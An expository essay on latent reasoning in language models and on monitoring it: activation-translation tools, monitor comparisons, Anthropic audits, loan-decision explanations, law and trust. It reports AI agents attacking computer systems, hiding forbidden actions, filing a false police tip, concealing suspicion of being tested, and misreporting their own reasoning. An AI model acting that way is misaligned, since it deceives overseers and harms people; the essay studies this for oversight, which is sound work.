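Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned to predict text, rather than training one from scratch for one kind of puzzle. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that this earlier training makes a large difference.

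The researchers began with Soft Thinking in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Most of its blends were close to a single token. The average uncertainty in the weights was 0.18 nats, about the same as for two tokens with weights of a little over 95% and a little under 5%. When the researchers replaced one blended input with the embedding of its most likely token, the model's internal states hardly changed. The average cosine similarity between the original and new states was 0.996, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. When the weights were more evenly split, the split was usually between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between ways of solving the problem.

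The researchers then gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal blends of several tokens. The model's uncertainty dropped sharply in its last layers, while a copy with random weights stayed uncertain throughout. This drop developed gradually across versions of Pythia saved during pretraining, so learning to predict the next token apparently teaches a model to settle on one.

For COCONUT, the researchers used ProsQA, a set of puzzles built on invented facts such as "Every dax is a wug". They fine-tuned four pretrained models on ProsQA, removed the latent steps, and checked whether the models could still answer. They also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles.

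| Model | Accuracy with latent steps | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Two layers, from scratch, average of three runs | 96.0% | 30.9% |

Removing the latent steps lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first latent step and remained so throughout. The model had learned a shortcut, working out the answer in a single pass and carrying it through the remaining steps. Someone who translated these steps into words would have seen the right answer at each one, but not how the model reached it.

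The models trained from scratch did depend on their latent steps, and those steps gave weight to several possible next points. Without latent steps, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, well below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. During training, the models learned to name the point n steps along the route after taking n latent steps. With no latent steps, a model may therefore name an early point instead of either destination. The drop is good evidence that the models need their latent steps, but its size does not measure how much reasoning those steps contain.

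Width also mattered. With about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model reached 96.0%, while a narrow 12-layer model reached only 72.4%. This fits the theory, in which every point needs its own direction.

### The claim of three or four paths

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about pretrained models in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*. Their method, Latent-SFT, compresses each stretch of a written solution into a weighted blend of token embeddings and trains the model to produce those blends itself. On four sets of easier mathematics problems, a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained this way averaged 55.8% with about 10 reasoning steps. The same model trained on written solutions averaged 53.8% with about 57 tokens.

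To count the paths in these latent steps, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. They measured how much probability each latent step gave to the tokens of each solution, averaged this over the steps, and turned the results into shares that add up to one. The effective number of paths is then

N = exp(−Σ P_m ln P_m)

where P_m is the share of solution m. If one solution has the whole share, N is 1, and if four have a quarter each, N is 4. The average was between 3 and 4. The researchers treated anything above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning, to allow for solutions that partly overlap.

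The overlap may be a bigger problem than that threshold allows for. In one of their examples, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and the owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 and doubles the remaining 9. Another adds 3 and 4 first, subtracts the sum from 16, and doubles the result. Both use the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2 and end at 18, so a latent step that gives weight to 16 adds to the score of both, even if the model is following only one. The averaging is also a problem, because a high score means that the probabilities at each step were spread over tokens from several solutions, but the model may not have carried any one alternative through from beginning to end.

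Deng and colleagues also did not test what happens when the latent steps are removed. On one of the problem sets, their model scored 52.4%, while a Llama model trained by another method to answer with no reasoning tokens scored 19.8%. This is indirect evidence that the steps matter, but it does not show that they hold several paths.

The disagreement may stem from differences in training. When COCONUT fine-tunes a pretrained model, it scores only the text that follows the latent steps, so training doesn't push the model to use those steps if it can find a shortcut. Pretraining has also already taught the model to settle on one token. Latent-SFT trains the latent steps directly, toward a blended distribution from which the model must be able to continue the solution. A pretrained model might therefore learn superposition only when training directly targets it.

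This explanation is untested, but the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one pretrained model by both methods on problems with two solutions that share no intermediate numbers. They would then delete the tokens of one solution from the latent blends, then those of the other, and then both. If the states hold two usable paths, the model should still answer correctly after losing either one and fail after losing both. Until then, it would be wise for an auditor who wants to translate a model's latent steps to remove them first and see whether the answer changes.

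### Tools for reading activations

The tools in this table all require access to the model's activations.

| Tool | What else it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's output matrix | A ranked list of tokens | Often unreadable away from the last layer or on open-ended tasks |
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | A score for that property | Finds only what someone thought to label, and may fail on new data |
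| Decoder trained with the model | Written solutions and a place in the model's training | A sentence or equation for each latent step | May learn a stock phrase |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two further copies of the model and a long training run | A few paragraphs of description | Invents details |

The logit lens is the cheapest. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to any state h:

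probabilities = softmax(U × h)

U is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the most likely token for a latent step in the divisor problem is "147", the model has probably just found the first remainder. The method works best when the state is already in the form the model uses for output. It produces only single tokens, so it cannot show a relationship such as "147 is the remainder and 462 comes next". When Deng and colleagues listed the most likely tokens for their model's latent steps on the duck problem, they got a jumble of digits and brackets, although the model then answered correctly.

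Newer lenses try to correct for the difference between layers. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses the average effect of small changes in a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, fits a separate correction to each group, and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as early work.

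A probe answers one question about a state, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w × h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training requires many states for which someone already knows the answer. A probe is quick to run and can pick up information that no single word expresses. But a high score means only that the state resembles the positive examples, and the resemblance may come from something else that those examples had in common.

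Wei and colleagues trained a latent-reasoning model called SIM-CoT with a decoder that has to reconstruct the first written step of a solution from the first latent state, the second step from the second state, and so on. This pushes each state to contain something a person could read. However, developers have to plan for the decoder before training and need written solutions to train on. The decoder can also reduce its errors by learning what solutions usually look like, without relying much on the state it is given.

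### Translating activations into paragraphs

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so there is no answer key for training a translator. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got round this by training two copies of a model together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the error

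L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. A good description is therefore one from which the other model can rebuild the numbers.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

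The error formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, and later penalised it for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

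The descriptions make false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction of the activation more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right subject also harmed it. A wrong detail on the right subject evidently still helps to identify the activation, so training does not remove it.

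Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules come from claims about the input, which a person can check against the text. They may not work as well for claims about what the model intends, which an overseer cares about most.

These autoencoders were trained on models that read and write text in the usual way. It is an open question whether they would work as well on the latent steps of a model like COCONUT.

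### Comparing written and latent reasoning directly

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) found that latent reasoning only sometimes makes a model harder to monitor, even when it removes the text that a monitor would read.

They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One answered immediately and one wrote out its steps. The other two used latent steps. One of these was trained with CODI, which teaches the model to match the internal state it would have had after written reasoning, and the other with SIM-CoT, which adds the decoder described above. They tested all four on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

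The property to detect was reliance on a hint. The researchers established it with the usual hint test, using a user's suggested answer as the hint. The suggestion was always correct. If it had been wrong, anyone could have detected reliance by checking whether the model repeated it, because the models hardly ever reached that answer on their own.

At first the models did not rely on hints consistently. CODI's accuracy in mathematics even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all the models further until the models used the hints. Along the way, they saved versions that relied on the hints to different degrees.

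They then compared three kinds of monitor. The first kind read the model's text, which for the latent models was only the answer. The second read the latent steps after the logit lens or the SIM-CoT decoder had turned them into text. The third were probes on the activations at the answer. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen case of reliance higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

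In this table, "new" means a different dataset for the same kind of task. The figures for familiar data were calculated from the reported averages on new data and the average change between the two. All the text monitors in it are language models trained to monitor.

| Reasoning | What the monitor used | Maths | New maths | Questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
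| None | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Latent (CODI) | Logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
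| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, written reasoning gave a clear advantage to a monitor that could read only text. For example, a model asked how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day might wrongly calculate 50 days, then answer 60 because the user suggested it. Such a contradiction between the last calculation and the answer is easy to see, and it appeared in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the user's hint but in only 4% of the others. The logit lens recovered most of this advantage for the latent models, because its output often included numbers from the calculation.

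On the everyday questions, however, the monitor that read written reasoning scored just 0.68, lower than monitors that saw only a latent model's answer. Several answers to such a question can sound reasonable, so a model can write a plausible argument for whichever one the user suggested. The answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the cases of reliance. To confirm that this was the cause, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in all the cases of reliance with reasoning from unrelated questions, which forced a mismatch with the answer, and the score rose to 0.82. An overseer therefore loses little by not having the written reasoning when it is mostly justification.

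The translation tools did not help with these questions. SIM-CoT's decoder kept producing a single pattern that began with "People", and the logit lens produced mostly short, unreadable fragments. Earlier studies, including Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' work on ProsQA, found that removing the latent steps does not reduce accuracy on this kind of question. The model may therefore not be using these steps, in which case there may be nothing in them to translate.

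Probes did best overall because the activations at the answer still carried a trace of the hint, however the model had reasoned. But they were the least reliable on new questions, where the SIM-CoT probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53. That is close to guessing and worse than the 0.63 scored by a simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint.

### How far that comparison carries

A model with a billion parameters and a few latent steps has little capacity for the long, unwritten plans that worry safety researchers, so the result is limited evidence about them. It is even weaker evidence about looped transformers, which the study did not include. These models also learned to follow hints through further training, and a habit learned that way may be easier to detect in the activations than one a model develops on its own.

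The larger limitation is that Ferreira and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They could run every question with and without the hint, label the results and train a probe on the labels. An overseer who wants to catch influences nobody has thought of has no labels to train with. A person reading written reasoning for one problem may notice another, which is an advantage that AUROC does not measure.

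Using correct hints may also have made the task easier. A model relies on a correct hint when it would otherwise have given a different, usually wrong, answer. A monitor can therefore score well by recognising questions that are too hard for the model, without detecting anything about the hint. This may be why a monitor scored 0.87 in mathematics on the model that did no reasoning. A bank checking whether an applicant's address had influenced a loan decision could not count on this shortcut.

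### Checking a translation

A fluent description of an activation is easy to believe, so an auditor needs ways to check whether it is true. The divisor problem illustrates three. Suppose a tool translates a latent state as "the remainder is 147".

1. **Predict.** Change the question from 1071 to 1072. The first remainder is now 148, and the translation should change to match.
2. **Intervene.** Edit the translation to read 154, turn both versions back into activations, and add the difference between them to the model's state. As with the same edit to written reasoning, a model that uses this state should now answer 154. A random change of the same size should not have that effect.
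3. **Compare with a known case.** Run the tool on a model that writes its steps, just before it writes the remainder, and count how often the translation agrees with what the model writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used all three approaches while auditing Claude models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers predicted that the training data contained translated questions paired with untranslated answers, and they found such data when they looked.

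In another case, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation indicated that it already planned to end on "rabbit". To test this, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the translation, along with the related words, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This partial success suggests that the plan was also stored somewhere the edit did not reach, or that the reconstruction was imperfect.

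An edit like this could work by making the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. A further experiment avoided that problem by using an edit that named no particular number. The system prompt included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the translation to say that even numbers would be penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change.

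Translations of a model's beliefs are harder to check against known answers. The translations suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so, but no one can confirm this directly. The researchers instead compared situations in which the suspicion should be stronger or weaker. Signs of it appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

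Their measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, or 4%. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if even one translation mentioned a test. If one translation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and these mistakes were independent, they alone would cause 5% of transcripts to be flagged. The comparison between groups is therefore more trustworthy than a flag on any one transcript.

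The audit also shows how much the translations need interpreting. In one case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis confirmed that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, which explains where the number came from but not why the model did not mention the conflict.

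### Use in production

Anthropic has since moved such tools from occasional audits into routine monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has turned away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

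Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has proved more practical. Anthropic now bases monitors of its models in production on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes.

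Because the translations often invent details, an alert from such a monitor is best treated as a reason to investigate, using the checks above. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the monitor may have missed something or the relevant information may lie in a layer it does not read. Outsiders cannot judge how often either happens with Claude, since only Anthropic has the activations. They can practise on open-weight models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made autoencoders for several of them.

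## Explaining a decision when the reasoning behind it is hidden

An auditor who has a model's activations can test a translation of them by experiment, but a loan applicant the model has turned down has to rely on the bank. If the bank uses a hosted model, it may have seen only a summary of the reasoning. The bank can still honestly explain a good deal, because much of what an applicant might want to know does not depend on that reasoning.

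### What the applicant may be asking

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a €15,000 loan over five years. She earns €31,000 a year. Repayments on the new loan and her €6,000 of existing debts would come to €450 a month, about 17% of her income. The bank's guideline sets a limit of 15%, though it allows exceptions. The bank gives the application and the guideline to a reasoning model, and the model refuses the loan. When she asks why, she could mean any of three things.

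| Her question | A possible answer | What the bank needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the refusal? | "Your postcode counted against you." | Evidence of how the model reached this result |
| What would justify it? | "Your repayments would exceed our guideline." | The application, the guideline and someone to compare them |
| What could I change? | "With an income of €37,000, you would probably have got the loan." | The ability to run the model on altered applications |

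Hidden reasoning mainly makes the question about causes harder to answer. A loan officer who has never seen the model's output can see that 17% is more than 15%, so the bank can justify the refusal without knowing how the model reached it. But that justification would not satisfy an applicant who suspects that the bank makes exceptions for people from other parts of town. To find out what she could change, the bank needs to run the model but not to read its reasoning.

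### The model's own account

The simplest approach is to ask the model why it made the decision. Suppose a model that refused a woman's loan application replies that repayments would take too large a share of her income. The arithmetic is right and the reason is legitimate, but the model may have refused for a different reason.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model can answer correctly and then explain its answer with a sensible method that it did not use. They traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding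 the tens.

The researchers suggested that the model learns to do sums and to explain them by separate processes. It learns to explain them by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying the 1. The researchers examined a small sum that an older model did without writing any steps, so the study does not show how often models misreport their methods. But the same could easily happen with loans. Written explanations of refusals usually mention income and debt, so a model that imitates them would probably cite income whether or not the postcode had influenced its decision.

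A summary of the withheld reasoning is closer to the decision, because it is based on text the model wrote before answering. In the invented case, the summary might read, "Compared repayments with the guideline and considered the applicant's circumstances." The word "circumstances" could include the postcode. The bank would have good reason to investigate if the summary mentioned the postcode explicitly. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the postcode played no part, the model used it without writing it down, or the summary left it out.

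### The smallest change that would have been enough

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. A statement of this kind can help someone understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, and the bank can produce it without looking inside the system. The search for it minimises

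λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered one, f(x′) is the system's result for the altered application, and y′ is the result the applicant wants. The first part of the formula penalises changes that fail to produce that result, and λ sets how heavily. The second part, d, penalises large changes. A model may give different results for the same application on different runs, so the bank could count an application as approved if the model approves it in most runs.

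Wachter and colleagues compare changes in income with changes in debt by dividing each change by how much that figure typically varies between people. If income typically varies by €8,000 and debt by €3,000, a €6,000 raise has a distance of 0.75, and clearing €6,000 of debt has a distance of 2. If either would be enough to change the decision, the search reports the raise because its distance is smaller.

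There is no natural measure of distance between postcodes, so the bank has to decide how much a change of address counts. If the bank sets it at 0.5, the search will report the postcode, but at 1 it will report income. If the bank treats the address as fixed, the search can never report the postcode. The applicant could therefore receive a true statement about her income and learn nothing about the postcode. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, but this helps only if the bank does not base them all on the same few details.

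### Testing altered applications

The bank can look directly for what influences the decision by changing one detail at a time and running each version many times. These results are invented and assume 200 runs of each version.

| Version of the application | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 24 | 12% |
| Income of €34,000 | 34 | 17% |
| Income of €37,000 | 108 | 54% |
| Existing debts cleared | 116 | 58% |
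| Postcode from a similar district | 26 | 13% |
| Postcode from a wealthier district | 142 | 71% |

A postcode from a wealthier district increases the approval rate by 59 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 51 to 67. A postcode from a similar district makes almost no difference, so the model is not simply reacting to an altered form. The raise to €34,000 adds five points, which could be due to chance.

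The model's explanation is partly right, because a large enough raise would have brought her repayments within the guideline and probably got her the loan. But an application from the wealthier district that breaks the guideline does better than one from her district that meets it, so a letter that mentioned only income would mislead her. An honest letter could say that her repayments were above the guideline, that the bank makes exceptions, and that its tests show her postcode strongly reduced her chance of getting one. The bank would also have to decide whether it could defend the postcode's influence and, if not, reassess her application without it.

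To find out whether hers is an isolated case, the bank could run the same test on 1,000 recent refusals. Suppose 180 become approvals when the postcode is changed to a wealthier one, and 40 become approvals when the applications are rerun unchanged. The wealthier postcode then probably accounts for around 140 of the 180 approvals.

These tests show that the postcode mattered but not how the model used it. The model might have relied on the district's default rate, inferred the applicant's ethnicity or associated the area with news stories about crime. An applicant and a court could reasonably care which it was, and hidden reasoning conceals this part of the cause. Further tests can narrow down the possibilities. For example, the bank could replace the postcodes with invented district names, each with a stated default rate. If the effect disappears when two invented districts have equal rates,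 the default rate becomes the most likely explanation.

The bank can also test only the details it thinks of. Taking out the postcode may not remove its influence, since the model could infer the district from the applicant's employer or school. And the tests have to use the version of the model that made the decision, but the provider may withdraw that version.

### Whether this asks more of machines than of people

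Banks have never demanded this kind of evidence from their loan officers, who may be no better at explaining their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. In the same way, an applicant's address could influence a loan officer to refuse a loan, and the officer could sincerely believe the reason was income.

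Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) drew on such findings in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* to argue that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. People expect a loan officer to explain a decision by giving reasons, not by describing what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the same level of explanation should generally be enough for machines.

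One reply is that an officer's explanation has other safeguards. A manager or a court can question the officer, compare the answers with earlier ones and punish a lie, and officers know this when they make decisions. The bank can question a model too, but it sees only the model's answer, and any penalty falls on the bank or the developer. This reply justifies asking more of the companies, since they respond to penalties, but it does not show that anyone needs to read the model's reasoning.

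Another reply is that people can judge a human explanation by comparison with other people, whose minds work in much the same way. A manager has some idea of how tiredness, dislike or a sales target affects a decision. This comparison is less reliable than it seems, because common beliefs about why people act can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders guessing at someone's reasons often gave the same ones as the person did, which suggests that both were relying on such beliefs. Still, psychologists have studied the typical human errors for decades, and managers can take precautions against them. The same common sense can be badly wrong about a model, as the addition experiment shows, because few people would have guessed how Claude did the sum.

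Scale also matters, because a biased loan officer may handle a few hundred applications a year, while a bank can use one model for every application it receives.

However, a bank can test a model in ways it cannot test a person. An officer shown the same application 200 times with only the postcode changed would remember it, but a model that starts afresh each time would not, so the bank can get better evidence about the model's decisions than about a person's. Zerilli and colleagues' objection is therefore persuasive against a rule that nobody may use a model whose reasoning they cannot read, but much weaker against a rule that requires banks to run tests that are easy to run on machines and nearly impossible to run on people.

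### What the law requires

European and American law both give a refused applicant a right to reasons, but neither gives her a right to see the model's reasoning.

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. This right applies to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was good, which did not fit the refusal.

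The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from giving one. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain the difference. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose the formula and her value for each factor. But the Court of Justice said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. By the same logic, a bank could not meet its duty by handing over thousands of words of raw chain of thought.

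The Court also said it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, so a letter to the loan applicant that mentioned only the €37,000 income would probably not be enough. The judgment gives no method for finding out what a system actually did, but a bank that relies on a hosted model can hardly describe the principles "actually applied" without tests like those above.

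Companies cannot avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can also demand any information they need from the company responsible and from a processor, a firm that handles data on that company's behalf. If the model's provider is a processor, an authority might be able to obtain reasoning that the bank has never seen, but the applicant cannot use this power herself.

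The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. Under the Act's current text (European Commission, *Article 86*), a person can ask the organisation using certain high-risk systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

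Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems like the bank's to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on the right before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 unless the design changes significantly, so some older lending systems could remain exempt for longer.

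The Act does not define a meaningful explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Court's interpretation of the GDPR should apply here too. It calls for official guidelines requiring an explanation to contain enough for a person to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. That would be a stronger right than the wording of Article 86 guarantees.

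Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires the lender to disclose its principal reasons but does not fix their number. According to the regulation and commentary quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

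A notice that named the postcode could therefore be very short, but one that named only income would be a problem if the postcode was a principal reason. The CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from its sample forms unless those reasons accurately identified why they had refused credit. An earlier circular, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not change the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

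### Who answers for a purpose that nobody can examine

An explanation can also help establish who is responsible for a harmful act. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, November 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. It begins with that year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

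The false tip illustrates the difficulty. A person who gives the police false information may have lied or made a mistake, and the law usually treats these differently. To decide which it was, a court looks at what the person knew and wanted, often through messages or notes. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a similar problem with hacking law, which assumes that a human intended the break-in. An AI agent's chain of thought is the closest thing it has to private notes. Korbak and colleagues observed that it may reveal an intent to misbehave that training has taught the model not to show in its output. Without it, investigators may be unable to tell whether a harmful aim came from a user's instructions, the developer's training or a plan the agent formed along the way.

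The law may need to know less about purposes than this suggests. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state. Courts regularly infer it from conduct or attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) would avoid the question of intent by treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judging the people and companies behind them by objective standards. California has moved in this direction with AB 316, a law that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously.

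The refused loan supports this view. We can hold the bank responsible for a postcode effect it could have found with a few hundred runs, whatever the model's purpose was. Further tests could help divide responsibility between the bank and the developer. For example, the bank's instructions to the model might include a table of default rates by district. If the postcode effect disappears when the bank removes the table, the bank's setup is probably the cause. If the effect remains, the developer's training is a more likely source.

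This works because a loan decision is easy to repeat. An agent's attack on a live computer system is much harder to recreate, because thousands of earlier events may have influenced what the agent did. METR's investigators could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so they depended heavily on its written reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter's argument is therefore stronger for rare, complicated acts by agents than for routine decisions. Even for those acts, a court could make a company pay without knowing why its agent acted. But the court would have more trouble deciding whether the company had been careless, and the company would have more trouble preventing a similar incident.

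Legal scholars disagree about how far existing law can cope with AI agents. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Law-Following AI*, proposing that agents be designed to obey the laws that bind humans. When such a law depends on intent, checking whether an agent has obeyed it again raises the problem of reading the agent's purposes, unless courts infer intent from conduct, as Gervais and Nay describe.

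Any of these approaches would need evidence from the time of the incident. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and still have no record of the reasoning that led to it.

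## Grounds for trust other than reading the reasoning

A bank that cannot read its model's reasoning can still have good grounds for using the model. It can check the results, study the model's record, rely on outsiders with better access, or restrict what the model may do so that less depends on it. In each case the bank still depends on somebody, and philosophers of trust have drawn useful distinctions about whom it depends on and for what.

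### Relying on a system and trusting people

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, while merely relying on them means depending on something else, such as their habits, fear or self-interest. For example, Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. Similarly, shoppers who no longer trust a shop after learning that someone poisoned food there may still buy from it because they rely on the owner to protect his profits.

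According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. An overseer mostly monitors and constrains an AI system, so by this account supervision is a form of reliance rather than trust.

The bank does not have to settle the open question of whether a model can have good will towards anyone. Good will depends on motives, and some of the best evidence of a model's motives would be the reasoning that the bank cannot read. But the bank can measure from outside how dependably the model behaves. When people talk about trusting an AI system, they can usually hope to justify only relying on it.

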